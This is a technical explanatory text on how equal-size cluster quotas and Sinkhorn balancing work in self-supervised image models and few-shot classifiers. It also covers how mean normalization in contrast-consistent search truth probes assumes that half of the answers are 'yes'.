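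SeLa's relabelling step needs predictions for the whole dataset, which is impractical for billions of images. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which instead balances each batch as it arrives.

SwAV makes two altered views of every image, and the network turns each view into a vector. It scores each vector against each of a set of prototypes, which are reference vectors learned during training. Sinkhorn balancing turns the scores for the batch into "codes" that spread the images equally over the prototypes. The network then learns to predict each view's code from the other view. Gradients do not pass back through the balancing step, so the codes act as fixed labels for that batch.

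Caron and colleagues used 3,000 prototypes and three rounds of balancing, which they found sufficient even though the codes are then only approximately balanced. In the four-statement example, the total was still 2.02 after three rounds. SwAV's predictions depend on exp(score/0.1) and its codes on exp(score/0.05), so the codes start from the square of the predicted probabilities, equivalent to λ = 2. At that setting, the third statement's target is 0.41.

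SwAV also leaves its codes soft, while SeLa rounds them to hard labels. When Caron and colleagues rounded the codes within batches, the network converged quickly but to a worse solution. They suggest that rounding is too aggressive when the codes come from a single batch.

An equal quota still permits a classifier that gives every statement a probability of one half. Caron and colleagues saw the same problem with many classes. When they made the codes too soft, all images got the same representation and each was assigned equally to all the prototypes. *Panda* (2025) describes a model for particle-physics data that uses SwAV's balancing step and also sharpens the targets, which works against this collapse.

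Small batches need another adjustment because, with 256 images and 3,000 prototypes, most prototypes cannot receive even one whole image. Caron and colleagues therefore kept a queue of the 3,840 vectors from the last 15 batches and balanced them together with the current 256. Only the codes of the current images entered the training loss. They started the queue after 15 passes through the data, because the network changed so fast early in training that the stored vectors disturbed convergence.

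With batches of 256 and this queue, SwAV reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet after 200 passes through the training data. MoCo v2 needed 800 passes and 65,536 stored vectors to reach 71.1%. With batches of 4,096 and longer training, SwAV reached 75.3%, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained on human labels.

The equal quota probably doesn't explain much of this performance. Caron and colleagues also made the same training improvements to DeepCluster, which groups images by k-means without an equal quota, and it scored 75.2% in SwAV's best setting. They present SwAV's advantage as practical, since it can learn from a single pass over a huge collection of images.

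### Sinkhorn steps in current vision models

Leading self-supervised vision models still use Sinkhorn balancing. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters. During training, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv3 replaces the original DINO's centering step with SwAV's Sinkhorn step, for both whole images and image patches. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses DINOv3 as a strong general-purpose baseline.

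Other recent models also use Sinkhorn balancing. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make the teacher's targets in an openly released model that matches or beats DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on many tasks. *dIon* (2026) describes a model for mass spectra, which are measurements used to identify molecules. The model has 16,384 prototypes, and its only safeguards against collapse are Sinkhorn balancing and a sharpened teacher.

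*LeJEPA* (2025) instead prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of features toward a round Gaussian, without a teacher or a student. However, methods without prototypes can still assume equal-sized groups. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved that VICReg, which has no prototypes and keeps features varied and uncorrelated, is a form of k-means under VICReg's usual settings. K-means works best when clusters are about equally large.

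DINOv3's training data are also partly balanced before the Sinkhorn step. Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion Instagram images, grouped them by similarity, and sampled across the groups to get 1.689 billion with balanced coverage of visual concepts. In a shorter test, a network trained on data selected this way identified plant and animal species with 81.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for raw data. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.4%. The selection changes more than class sizes, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from matching the data to the quota.

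Making the clusters equal in size also does not determine what they represent. Venkataramanan and colleagues give the example of vehicles, which a network could group by manufacturer, color or model year.

Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, trained a network, CAPI, to use the visible part of an image to predict which clusters the hidden patches belong to. They used Sinkhorn balancing to keep clusters from becoming empty, but during training the clusters began to reflect where a patch was in the image instead of what it showed. In the extreme case, the network can achieve zero loss by predicting only a patch's position.

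The quota cannot prevent clustering by position, because each position occurs once in every image, so clusters based on position can easily be equal in size. Such clusters resemble the classifier that checks whether a statement contains a number, which is balanced but does not distinguish true statements from false ones.

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by balancing the patches separately at each position. Every cluster then appears equally often at every position, so the clusters carry no information about position. This constraint is stronger than the original quota because it assumes that each kind of content is equally common everywhere in the frame, but sky, for example, usually appears near the top of a photograph.

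### Why many clusters soften the quota

Assran and colleagues also proved that SwAV amounts to k-means with strictly equal cluster sizes. They warn that when the classes are unequal in size, the clusters can follow features unrelated to them. Suppose a collection has 90 dog photographs and 10 cat photographs. Two equal clusters cannot separate the dogs from the cats, but they might separate indoor from outdoor photographs if those divide evenly.

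With more clusters, the same collection is not a problem, since ten clusters of ten photographs can consist of nine dog clusters and one cat cluster. Equal clusters can make up unequal classes as long as the clusters are small enough.

Asano and colleagues tested SeLa on unequal versions of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In the light version they removed half of the truck images. In the heavy version they removed 10% of one class, 20% of a second, and so on. They compared SeLa, with 128 clusters, to a version that used k-means instead of the quota and to a network trained on human labels. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary balanced test set. "Linear" means a classifier trained with labels on the frozen features, and "neighbors" means each test image gets its label from the most similar training images.

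| Method | Linear, balanced data | Linear, heavy imbalance | Neighbors, balanced data | Neighbors, heavy imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 90.2% | 86.8% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| SeLa, 128 equal clusters | 79.8% | 77.2% | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| SeLa with k-means | 77.5% | 75.2% | 64.7% | 60.7% |

Under heavy imbalance, SeLa lost 2.6 points on the linear test and the supervised network lost 3.4. Under light imbalance, SeLa lost only 0.3 points. Asano and colleagues concluded that their method doesn't need equal-sized classes in the data. Some of the loss under heavy imbalance must come from having fewer images, since the supervised network lost accuracy too. The k-means version lost slightly less than the quota version, 2.3 points against 2.6 on the linear test and 4.0 against 5.3 on the neighbors test. The quota may therefore have made the loss slightly larger, but it still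 gave better features on every measure.

The arithmetic explains why the loss could be so small. If the tenth class kept all its images, the heavy version has 27,500 images in classes of 500 to 5,000. With only ten clusters, each would hold 2,750 images, so even a perfect grouping could match at most 77% of the images to their classes.

With 128 clusters, each holds about 215 images, so the largest class can fill about 23 clusters and the smallest about two. If the images were sorted by class and cut into 128 equal pieces, at most nine pieces would contain more than one class, because there are only nine boundaries between classes. Labeling each piece with its most common class would be correct for at least 96% of the images.

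Because of the quota, a class smaller than one cluster still has to share its cluster with examples from other classes, and a very common class has to be split into many parts. *DOS* (2025), which covers 3D scenes, found that using the prototypes equally split common surfaces such as roads into too many parts, so it replaces the equal target with an uneven one.

The number of clusters matters little once there are enough. Caron and colleagues found that going from 3,000 to 100,000 prototypes changed SwAV's ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.3 points. In SeLa, 3,000 clusters worked better than 1,000, the number of classes in ImageNet, and slightly better than 10,000.

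A truth probe has only two classes, so any true statements beyond the quota get labelled false. A researcher could give the probe ten clusters and decide afterwards which ones contain true statements, but that requires at least one checked statement per cluster, and a method without labels has none. The clusters might also follow the topics of the statements instead of their truth, and then one checked statement would be little evidence about the rest of its cluster. In the CIFAR-10 test, the quota did not apply to the final answers, because those came from classifiers trained on human labels.

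### Exact quotas on small batches

A two-class quota causes errors even when half of all statements are true, because a batch is a random sample. In a batch of 32 drawn from a balanced population, the share of true statements has a standard deviation of √(0.25/32), or 8.8 percentage points. Only 14% of such batches contain exactly 16 true statements, so an exact quota forces errors in the other 86%. Even a perfect classifier would have to mislabel an average of 7% of statements across all batches to meet the quota.

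| Statements balanced together | Standard deviation of the true share | Groups that are exactly half true | Average error forced by the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 points | 14% | 7.0% |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 4,096 | 0.8 points | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The last row matches SwAV's queue, which adds 3,840 stored vectors to a batch of 256. With two classes, a queue of that size would reduce the average forced error from 2.5% to 0.6%. A truth probe often doesn't need a queue, because its training set may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand statements. Sinkhorn can then balance the whole set at once, as in SeLa.

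A batch with too many true statements pushes the borderline ones toward "false", and a batch with too few pushes them toward "true". Over many batches, these sampling errors mostly blur the targets of borderline statements and leave the threshold roughly where it was. But if the equal split is wrong because 75% of all statements are true, nearly every batch pushes borderline statements toward "false", and larger batches only make that push more consistent.

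A large set of prototypes makes even a large batch effectively small. DINOv3 has 256,000 prototypes for whole images and trains on batches of 4,096 images, which is more than 60 prototypes per image. Exact balance would require each image to spread its weight over dozens of prototypes. Even with SwAV's 3,000 prototypes and 4,096 vectors, each prototype's quota is less than one and a half images. A group of 4,096 images contains about four from each ImageNet class on average, but about one group in 60 contains none from a given class. Balancing then assigns a full quota of other images to the prototypes that normally collect that class.

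## What unequal classes do to balanced image classifiers

Assran and colleagues linked SwAV and VICReg to k-means. They also tested how much such methods depend on balanced batches by building batches that left out nearly every class.

### Why k-means favors equal groups

K-means divides points into groups so that the squared distances from the points to their group centers add up to as little as possible. Splitting the data in two along some feature lowers this total by

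N × s(1 − s) × gap²,

where N is the number of points, s is the share on one side of the split, and the gap is the distance between the centers of the two sides. Suppose again that 90% of the photographs show dogs and 10% show cats, with half of each kind taken indoors. Then s(1 − s) is 0.09 for a split by animal and 0.25 for a split by setting. K-means separates the animals only if the gap between dogs and cats is at least 1.67 times the gap between indoor and outdoor scenes. If only 1% of the photographs show cats, the gap must be five times as large.

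SwAV's quota makes this preference strict. Masked Siamese Networks (MSN) trains a network to give a partly hidden image the same prototype as the full image, and adds an entropy bonus on the batch's average assignment. Assran and colleagues showed that this amounts to soft k-means, in which an image can belong partly to several groups, with a penalty on unequal groups. SimCLR has no prototypes. It pulls two views of one image together and pushes different images apart. The k-means result for VICReg also applies to SimCLR under the conditions that make the two objectives equivalent.

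In the VICReg proof, however, each group consists of the altered copies of a single image, so the algebra alone doesn't establish a preference for equal classes, and the experiments matter more.

### Training on two classes at a time

Assran and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with two kinds of batches. Balanced batches contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. Lopsided batches contained only two classes for MSN and VICReg (batch size 1,024) and eight for SimCLR (batch size 4,096). The classes changed from batch to batch, and each image was equally likely to appear under either scheme, so the data stayed the same overall.

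They also tested two methods that don't compute statistics over the batch. MAE hides parts of an image and trains the network to reconstruct the pixels. Data2vec predicts features instead of pixels and relies on its architecture and settings to avoid collapse. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier trained with labels on each network's features.

| Method | Safeguard computed over the batch | Balanced batches | Lopsided batches |
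|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Pushes different images apart | 66.9% | 55.8% |
| MSN | Entropy of the average assignment | 77.1% | 59.4% |
| VICReg | Variance and covariance of the features | 69.1% | 51.4% |
| data2vec | None | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| MAE | None | 65.9% | 65.8% |

When the linear classifier had only 1% of the labels, the drop grew to 38.2 points for MSN and 30.5 for VICReg. MAE is the clearer comparison here, since data2vec's features were poor under both schemes.

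MSN's 1,024 prototypes help explain the drop in performance. A lopsided batch holds about 512 images of each of its two classes, and the entropy bonus is largest when these images spread evenly over all the prototypes. To spread them out, the network has to separate images of the same class by features other than class. Pictures generated from the learned prototypes showed consistent shapes, poses and textures after lopsided training, but specific ImageNet classes after balanced training. All three batch-dependent methods improved slightly on one test of judging distance, which depends less on recognizing objects.

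These batches came from a balanced dataset but were much more lopsided than random sampling would produce. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) separates two problems that this kind of test can mix together, batches that represent the dataset badly and datasets that contain unequal classes.

Their method addresses the first problem. Twice per pass through the data, it computes a target for every image from the features of the whole dataset and stores the targets in ordinary memory. One version ranks all the images along random directions and gives each image the value its rank would have in a normal distribution. Conventional training ranks only the images in the current batch.

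Almpanakis and Kreshuk then compared the direction in which each version pushes an image's features. Stored targets gave nearly the same direction as the full dataset, while small batches could push the opposite way. But as they removed more images from some classes, the full-dataset direction moved away from the one that would weight all classes equally. They concluded that stored targets correct the estimate of the full-dataset direction but not the class imbalance. Even so, on medical images with some classes made rare, stored targets raised recall on those classes by 6.2 to 10.7 points over the matching batch methods.

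By this distinction, most of the 17.7-point losses probably came from unrepresentative batches, because ImageNet as a whole stayed balanced. A truth probe fitted to all its statements at once is subject only to the other problem, unequal classes in the whole dataset.

### Giving the network an uneven target

To study that problem, Assran and colleagues replaced MSN's entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward chosen shares, like the one Gomes and colleagues used, and called the result Prior Matching for Siamese Networks (PMSN). They mainly used a power law, in which the target share of the kth prototype is proportional to 1/k^τ. A larger τ makes the shares more unequal.

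They first tried it on gray CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit in one corner. The ten kinds of photograph were equally common, but the digits followed a power law with τ = 0.5, so the most common digit appeared on about 20% of the images and the rarest on about 6%. Images with similar features had the same digit when the target followed the same power law, but different digits when the target was uniform. The researchers concluded that the network had discarded the digit information in the uniform case.

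This is direct evidence that a wrong target can change what a network detects, as well as where its threshold lies. The KL divergence between the digits' shares and equal shares is only 0.07 nats, which would normally be a mild penalty. But the researchers gave this term a weight of 100 in the digit experiment, against 5 in their larger experiment with uneven classes, so it acted almost like a fixed quota.

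The larger experiment used iNaturalist 2018, a collection of about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 plant and animal species, some with many more photographs than others. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers on the resulting features for three tasks: naming iNaturalist species, sorting the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, and recognizing kinds of places.

| Training images | Target shares | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 | Places |
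|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Equal | 29.1% | 59.4% | 36.9% |
| iNaturalist | Power law, τ = 0.25 | 30.1% | 60.1% | 37.7% |
| iNaturalist | True species shares | 32.1% | 60.3% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet | Equal | 41.9% | 81.7% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet | Power law, τ = 0.25 | 22.0% | 63.8% | 38.3% |

On uneven data, using the true species shares as the target improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and a rough power law gained a third of that on iNaturalist. On nearly balanced ImageNet, the same power law lowered accuracy by 15.7 to 19.9 points, although its exponent was not extreme. With 8,142 prototypes, τ = 0.25 makes the largest target share about 9.5 times the smallest. An uneven target is therefore risky without evidence about the data.

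Calculating the true shares required labels. Assran and colleagues suggest that captions or hashtags might provide an estimate, and they don't claim to have solved training on uneven data. They also tried sampling rare species more often to even out the batches, but this lowered iNaturalist accuracy from 29.1% to 23.4%, perhaps because the network saw the same few rare images repeatedly and missed many common ones.

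### An exact quota against an adjustable bonus

The experiments above trained the whole network, whereas a truth probe reads activations from a fixed language model. Few-shot image classification is closer to the probe's situation, because researchers freeze a trained network and fit a small classifier on its features, using only a few labelled images of each new class. Some methods, called transductive, classify all the test images together instead of separately, which lets them impose a balance rule on the answers.

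Standard benchmarks gave every class the same number of test images, which exactly suits such a rule. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) used uneven test sets instead. Each task had five classes and 75 test images, with class shares drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces proportions that add up to one. A very large value of its concentration parameter *a* gives nearly equal shares, and smaller values give more uneven ones. At the paper's setting of *a* = 2, a class's share averages 20% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

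The table compares two transductive methods with different balance rules. PT-MAP uses Sinkhorn balancing to give each class exactly a fifth of the test images. TIM's objective combines an ordinary loss on the labelled images with the marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy. Accuracy is for mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 network. Numbers in parentheses are the change from balanced test sets.

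| Method | Balance rule | 1 label per class | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | None, classifies images separately | 63.0% | 80.1% | 86.1% |
| PT-MAP | Exact equal quota | 60.1% (−16.8) | 67.1% (−18.2) | 70.4% (−17.4) |
| TIM, tuned weight | Entropy bonus | 67.3% (−4.5) | 79.8% (−4.1) | 84.2% (−3.7) |
| α-TIM | Modified entropy bonus | 67.4% | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Across all the datasets and networks tested, PT-MAP lost between 16.8 and 20.4 points. On uneven tasks it did worse than SimpleShot, a simple method that classifies each test image without using the others.

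The equal quota explains the size of the loss. With five classes and a = 2, the drawn class shares differ from equal shares by an average of 24% of the images, so the quota limits even a perfect classifier to about 76%. PT-MAP's best result on any uneven test was 74.0%, close enough to this limit that more labels could hardly have helped. That result came from a larger network with 20 labels per class, and the same setup scored 91.7% on balanced tasks.

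TIM's smaller drop in accuracy depended on how heavily the marginal entropy was weighted. With the weight from TIM's original paper, accuracy fell by about 18 points, as much as with the hard quota. Reducing the weight cut the drop to about 4 points. Veilleux and colleagues chose the lower weight using separate labelled tasks that also had unequal classes, and accuracy fell sharply when the weight was far from the best value.

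In *Knowledge Fermentation*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) found the same thing on more recent networks, fitting classifiers to frozen image and text networks, including DINOv2. When they replaced balanced test sets with more lopsided ones, drawn with Dirichlet class shares at a = 0.5, TIM lost 21.9 points and PT-MAP lost 21.7. Their own method, which doesn't constrain the class shares, lost 5.6. They tuned TIM for each number of labels, but not for each degree of imbalance.

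On Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs whose classes are naturally unbalanced, TIM and PT-MAP scored about twenty points or more below methods that classify each image separately. *DirPA* (2026) reports similar drops in crop mapping, citing a 2024 study in which balanced test sets systematically overestimated accuracy.

The balance assumption can help a lot when it is correct. In tests by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues on balanced or nearly balanced text datasets, TIM reached 73.8% with one label per class, compared with 54.7% for logistic regression on the labels alone.

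### An entropy that is flatter in the middle

Instead of lowering the weight, Veilleux and colleagues changed the shape of the entropy. Their α-entropy is

H_α(p) = (1 − Σ pₖ^α) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. For any positive α, it is still largest when the classes have equal probability and zero when one class has all the probability. The method α-TIM uses it for both the marginal and the conditional term.

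What changes is how strongly the term pushes at different class shares. If two classes have shares p and 1 − p, the push on the log-odds of p back toward one half is

(α / (α − 1)) × p(1 − p) × (p^(α−1) − (1 − p)^(α−1)).

The table gives this push for three values of α.

| Share of the larger class | Ordinary entropy (α = 1) | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.097 | 0.096 | 0.003 |
| 70% | 0.178 | 0.168 | 0.009 |
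| 90% | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.039 |
| 99% | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

With α = 10, there is almost no push toward balance at a 60/40 split, and the push at 90/10 is about 15 times as strong. With ordinary entropy, the push at 90/10 is only twice as strong as at 60/40. The large-α version tolerates moderate imbalance but still resists collapse, because it is at 65% of its maximum at 90/10 and falls to zero at 100/0. Ordinary entropy is at only 47% of its maximum at 90/10.

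The even split is still the optimum, as Veilleux and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of 100 statements, 90 of them true, a certain, correct classifier scores lower than a certain one that splits the statements evenly, whatever α is. The exponent changes how confident the even split must be to outscore the certain, correct classifier. That threshold is 88% under ordinary entropy, 96% with α = 10 and 80% with α = 2, so for two classes a slightly larger exponent favors the wrong split.

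In the mini-ImageNet tests in the table above, α-TIM outperformed the tuned TIM by 2.7 to 3.7 points with five or more labels per class and equalled it with one. A poorly chosen α also did less damage than a poorly chosen weight on ordinary entropy. In the 2026 comparison by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, α-TIM scored 60.1% and TIM scored 40.1% when half of the classes were missing from the test images. Their own classifier, which used only the labelled images, scored 57.0%.

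On balanced validation tasks, the best α was close to 1, the value at which α-TIM reduces to TIM. Choosing α therefore means making an assumption about how uneven the classes are, though a looser one than specifying their proportions.

### Carrying the results over to true and false

The labelled images in these tasks help prevent collapse, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer gets most of the labelled ones wrong, and the ordinary loss penalizes that. Veilleux and colleagues measured how much the entropy bonus adds by removing it from TIM on the uneven tasks. They had tuned the bonus's weight, so the comparison is biased toward keeping it.

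| Labels per class | Effect of removing the marginal entropy, across five tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loses 17.0 to 26.2 points |
| 5 | Between a loss of 1.3 and a gain of 2.1 |
| 10 | Gains 1.8 to 3.2 points |

The balance rule was harmful with ten labels per class but essential with one. A truth probe without labels has even less supervision than the one-label case in this table, so it can't simply omit the rule. It also lacks the labelled validation tasks used to tune the weight and α. The advantage of soft constraints over hard ones is therefore less certain for truth probes than the 4-point and 18-point losses suggest.

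A wrong quota causes errors even with only two classes. If the share of true statements varies from dataset to dataset according to a Dirichlet distribution with a = 2, the larger class holds 69% of the statements on average, and an equal quota forces an average error of 19%, compared with 24% for five classes. Real datasets may be much less balanced, and some may be missing a class.

Dropping the balance rule is especially dangerous with two classes. In *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026) study models that label each pixel of an image as foreground or background, and prove that making predictions more confident can drive every pixel to the larger class. In their model, n₀ pixels start with foreground log-odds −a and n₁ start with +a, and training can only add the same number b, initially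 zero, to every pixel's log-odds.

If n₀ is larger than n₁, even by a single pixel, and the starting confidence is at most about 68%, gradient descent on the average entropy lowers b without limit. At the start, each pixel pushes b toward its own class with equal force, so b moves toward the larger class. This raises the classifier's confidence on the majority pixels and lowers it on the minority pixels, which strengthens the majority's push and weakens the minority's. In a linear truth probe, the added constant plays the same role as b.

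The theorem covers a simplified case, but similar failures occurred in practice. On skin-lesion images, where the lesion is often a small part of the picture, adapting a model's text prompts to reduce entropy lowered its Dice score to 0.006. Dice measures the overlap between predicted and real regions from 0 to 1. Adapting another part of the model in the same way lowered Dice from 0.486 to 0.427, though this second adaptation improved results on a different dataset whose regions were less uneven in size.

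Wang and colleagues' remedy gives the two classes equal influence on the loss without forcing them to be the same size. They take the most confident 20% of the pixels currently labelled background and the most confident 20% of those labelled foreground, average the loss within each group, and weight the two averages equally. A background nine times as large as the foreground therefore has no more influence. In the simplified model, if the selected pixels have the right labels, b = 0 is the only optimum, whatever the class sizes.

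The rule assumes that both classes are present and that the starting predictions are right about the confident pixels of each. The image model could meet this condition because it had already learned to connect images with words. If the model labels no pixel as foreground, that class contributes nothing to the loss, so the rule cannot reverse a complete collapse. A truth probe that starts from random weights has no such prior training. Its most confident answers may reflect the topic of a statement or the presence of a number, and giving both groups equal weight would then reinforce that division.

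## How truth probes assume that half the answers are yes

Burns and colleagues train their truth probe on contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so half of all the statements are true whatever the questions are about. The probe therefore needs no quota on its answers. It imposes a share of one half on the statements, which is correct without anyone having to check an answer.

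The questions themselves may be less balanced. For these probes, π is the yes-share, the proportion of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Building contrast pairs doesn't change it. If 90% of the questions have the answer "yes", then 90% of the "yes" statements are true and 10% of the "no" statements are. Angsten and Hays (2023) drew this distinction in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* and showed that a preprocessing step in the method makes sense only when the yes-share is one half.

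### The objective of contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues call their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). A language model processes both statements of a pair, and the researchers record its activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word). A linear probe turns each list of activations, φ, into a probability that the statement is true:

p = σ(θ·φ + b).

Here θ holds the probe's weights, b is the added constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "no" statement, CCS minimizes the average over all pairs of

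(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one statement gets a probability of zero. The table gives both losses for one pair.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, answer is yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, answer is no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
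| One half to every statement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "True" to every statement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "False" to every statement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "True" to every "yes" statement, "false" to every "no" statement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two losses penalize every constant classifier. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) noticed that the confidence loss favors low probabilities for no good reason, so answering "false" to everything gets a lower loss than answering "true" to everything. Their symmetric version gives both the same loss.

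The probe answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above one half, which happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The constant b raises or lowers both probabilities together, so it can't change which is larger. The answer therefore depends only on whether θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is above zero. Unlike an ordinary linear classifier, a CCS probe can't shift its threshold during training.

The losses also don't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues report accuracy for whichever orientation scores better, which requires labels. They suggest settling this without labels by using the fact that if two statements have opposite truth values, the claim that both are true must be false.

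### A perfect score for reading the last word

The probe in the last row of the table checks only whether a statement ends in "yes" or "no". It has zero loss but answers "yes" to every question, so its accuracy equals the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". This is the earlier collapse, now across questions instead of statements. A linear probe can easily learn this solution, because the last word strongly affects the activations recorded at that word.

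Farquhar and colleagues proved more generally that a probe has the lowest possible CCS loss if it sorts questions into two groups by any rule, such as whether the question mentions a number, and answers "yes" for one group and "no" for the other. Always answering "yes" is the simplest case. The theorem does not show whether a linear probe can express a given rule or whether training would find it.

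Burns and colleagues remove the last-word solution by mean normalization. They average the activations of all "yes" statements, subtract this average from each of them, and do the same for the "no" statements:

φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻.

Each group now averages zero in every direction, so the scores θ·(φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻) also average zero over the questions. The scores can't all be positive, so no linear probe can answer "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they found this less essential.

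Subtracting a mean removes only the part of the last word's effect that is the same for every question. If "yes" changes the activations differently after different kinds of question, some of that difference remains. Cluster normalization addresses this problem.

### Finding the direction by its variance

In the simpler alternative, Burns and colleagues skip the two losses and find the direction along which the normalized differences φ̃⁺ − φ̃⁻ vary most, the top principal component. Questions on one side of zero along this direction get the answer "yes" and the rest get "no". The reasoning is that the two statements in a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so most of the remaining variation should come from truth.

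The principal-component probe works about as well as CCS. Averaged over five language models and ten datasets with balanced labels, it was right on 70.1% of questions and CCS on 71.2%. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also searched for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, one on each side of zero, and reached 70.2%.

The similarity has a mathematical explanation, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, set out. Let x and y be the scores of the "yes" and "no" statements along some direction after normalization. Both average zero, so

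variance of (x − y) = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy.

The squared scores are large when the scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A direction along which the pair differences vary a lot therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each of the two losses in turn to test which matters more. On Amazon product reviews, CCS reached 93% accuracy. Without the consistency loss it reached 94%, and without the confidence loss 67%. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone also pointed much closer to the directions of highest variance. Their explanation is that consistency is easy to satisfy along a direction where the activations barely vary, because every probability there is close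 to one half. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found something similar with a method that generalizes the principal-component probe. The variance term helped and the consistency term did harm on average across the network's layers, although all the effects were small.

CCS is no longer the most accurate label-free method. Wen and colleagues' method, which chooses labels that predict one another, reached 77.0% accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, against 67.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, against 63.0% for CCS. Both CCS figures use its best layer and better orientation. CCS probes are still widely used as a comparison, and recent work, such as that of Canavan and colleagues, normalizes them in the same way.

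### What subtracting the means takes away

Suppose the language model represents truth along a single direction, adding v to the activations of each true statement and −v to those of each false one. The words "yes" and "no" also each add their own fixed vector. This simple model is meant to show what normalization does, and real activations are messier.

If nine of ten questions have the answer "yes" and v has length 1, then nine "yes" statements sit at +1 along v and one sits at −1, so their average is 0.8. Subtracting this average leaves the nine at 0.2 and the other at −1.8. The "no" statements have an average of −0.8, and subtracting it leaves nine at −0.2 and one at 1.8. Normalization therefore changes truth's contribution to the pair difference from +2 to +0.4 for each yes-question, and from −2 to −3.6 for the no-question.

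In general, the "yes" statements average (2π − 1)v along the truth direction and the "no" statements average −(2π − 1)v. Subtracting these leaves a pair difference of

4(1 − π) for a yes-question and −4π for a no-question.

The two kinds of question are always 4 apart, but zero lies midway between them only when the yes-share π is one half. Otherwise, the more common kind is closer to zero.

The difference between the two group averages is the effect of "yes" minus the effect of "no", plus a truth term, 2(2π − 1)v. Normalization is meant to remove the effect of the words and keep the truth, but the averages combine the two. It therefore assumes that half the answers are "yes", which makes the truth term zero. The averages alone can't show whether this assumption holds, because a strong word effect and an unbalanced set of answers can produce the same difference.

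Other ways of erasing the last word's effect also assume that half the answers are yes. EleutherAI used the LEACE procedure to remove all linear information about which half of a pair an activation came from. LEACE must make the two groups' averages equal, because a linear classifier could use any difference to tell the groups apart. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the differences before measuring variance, so it makes the same assumption even without a separate normalization step.

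The variance of the pair differences along v is

π × 16(1 − π)² + (1 − π) × 16π² = 16π(1 − π).

It equals 4 when half the answers are yes. It falls to 36% of that value when 90% are yes, and to 4% of it when 99% are. If every answer is yes, it is zero, and normalization has removed truth from the data.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The shift in the scores can ruin a probe's answers even if the probe has found the exact truth direction. The table shows how the answers change with the yes-share when each pair difference includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe projects the differences onto v and cuts at zero.

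| Yes-share | Average score, yes-questions | Average score, no-questions | Share answered "yes" | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | −2.00 | 50% | 97.7% | 50% |
| 75% | 1.00 | −3.00 | 63% | 88.1% | 75% |
| 90% | 0.40 | −3.60 | 59% | 69.0% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 51% | 52.1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0.00 | none | 50% | 50.0% | 100% |

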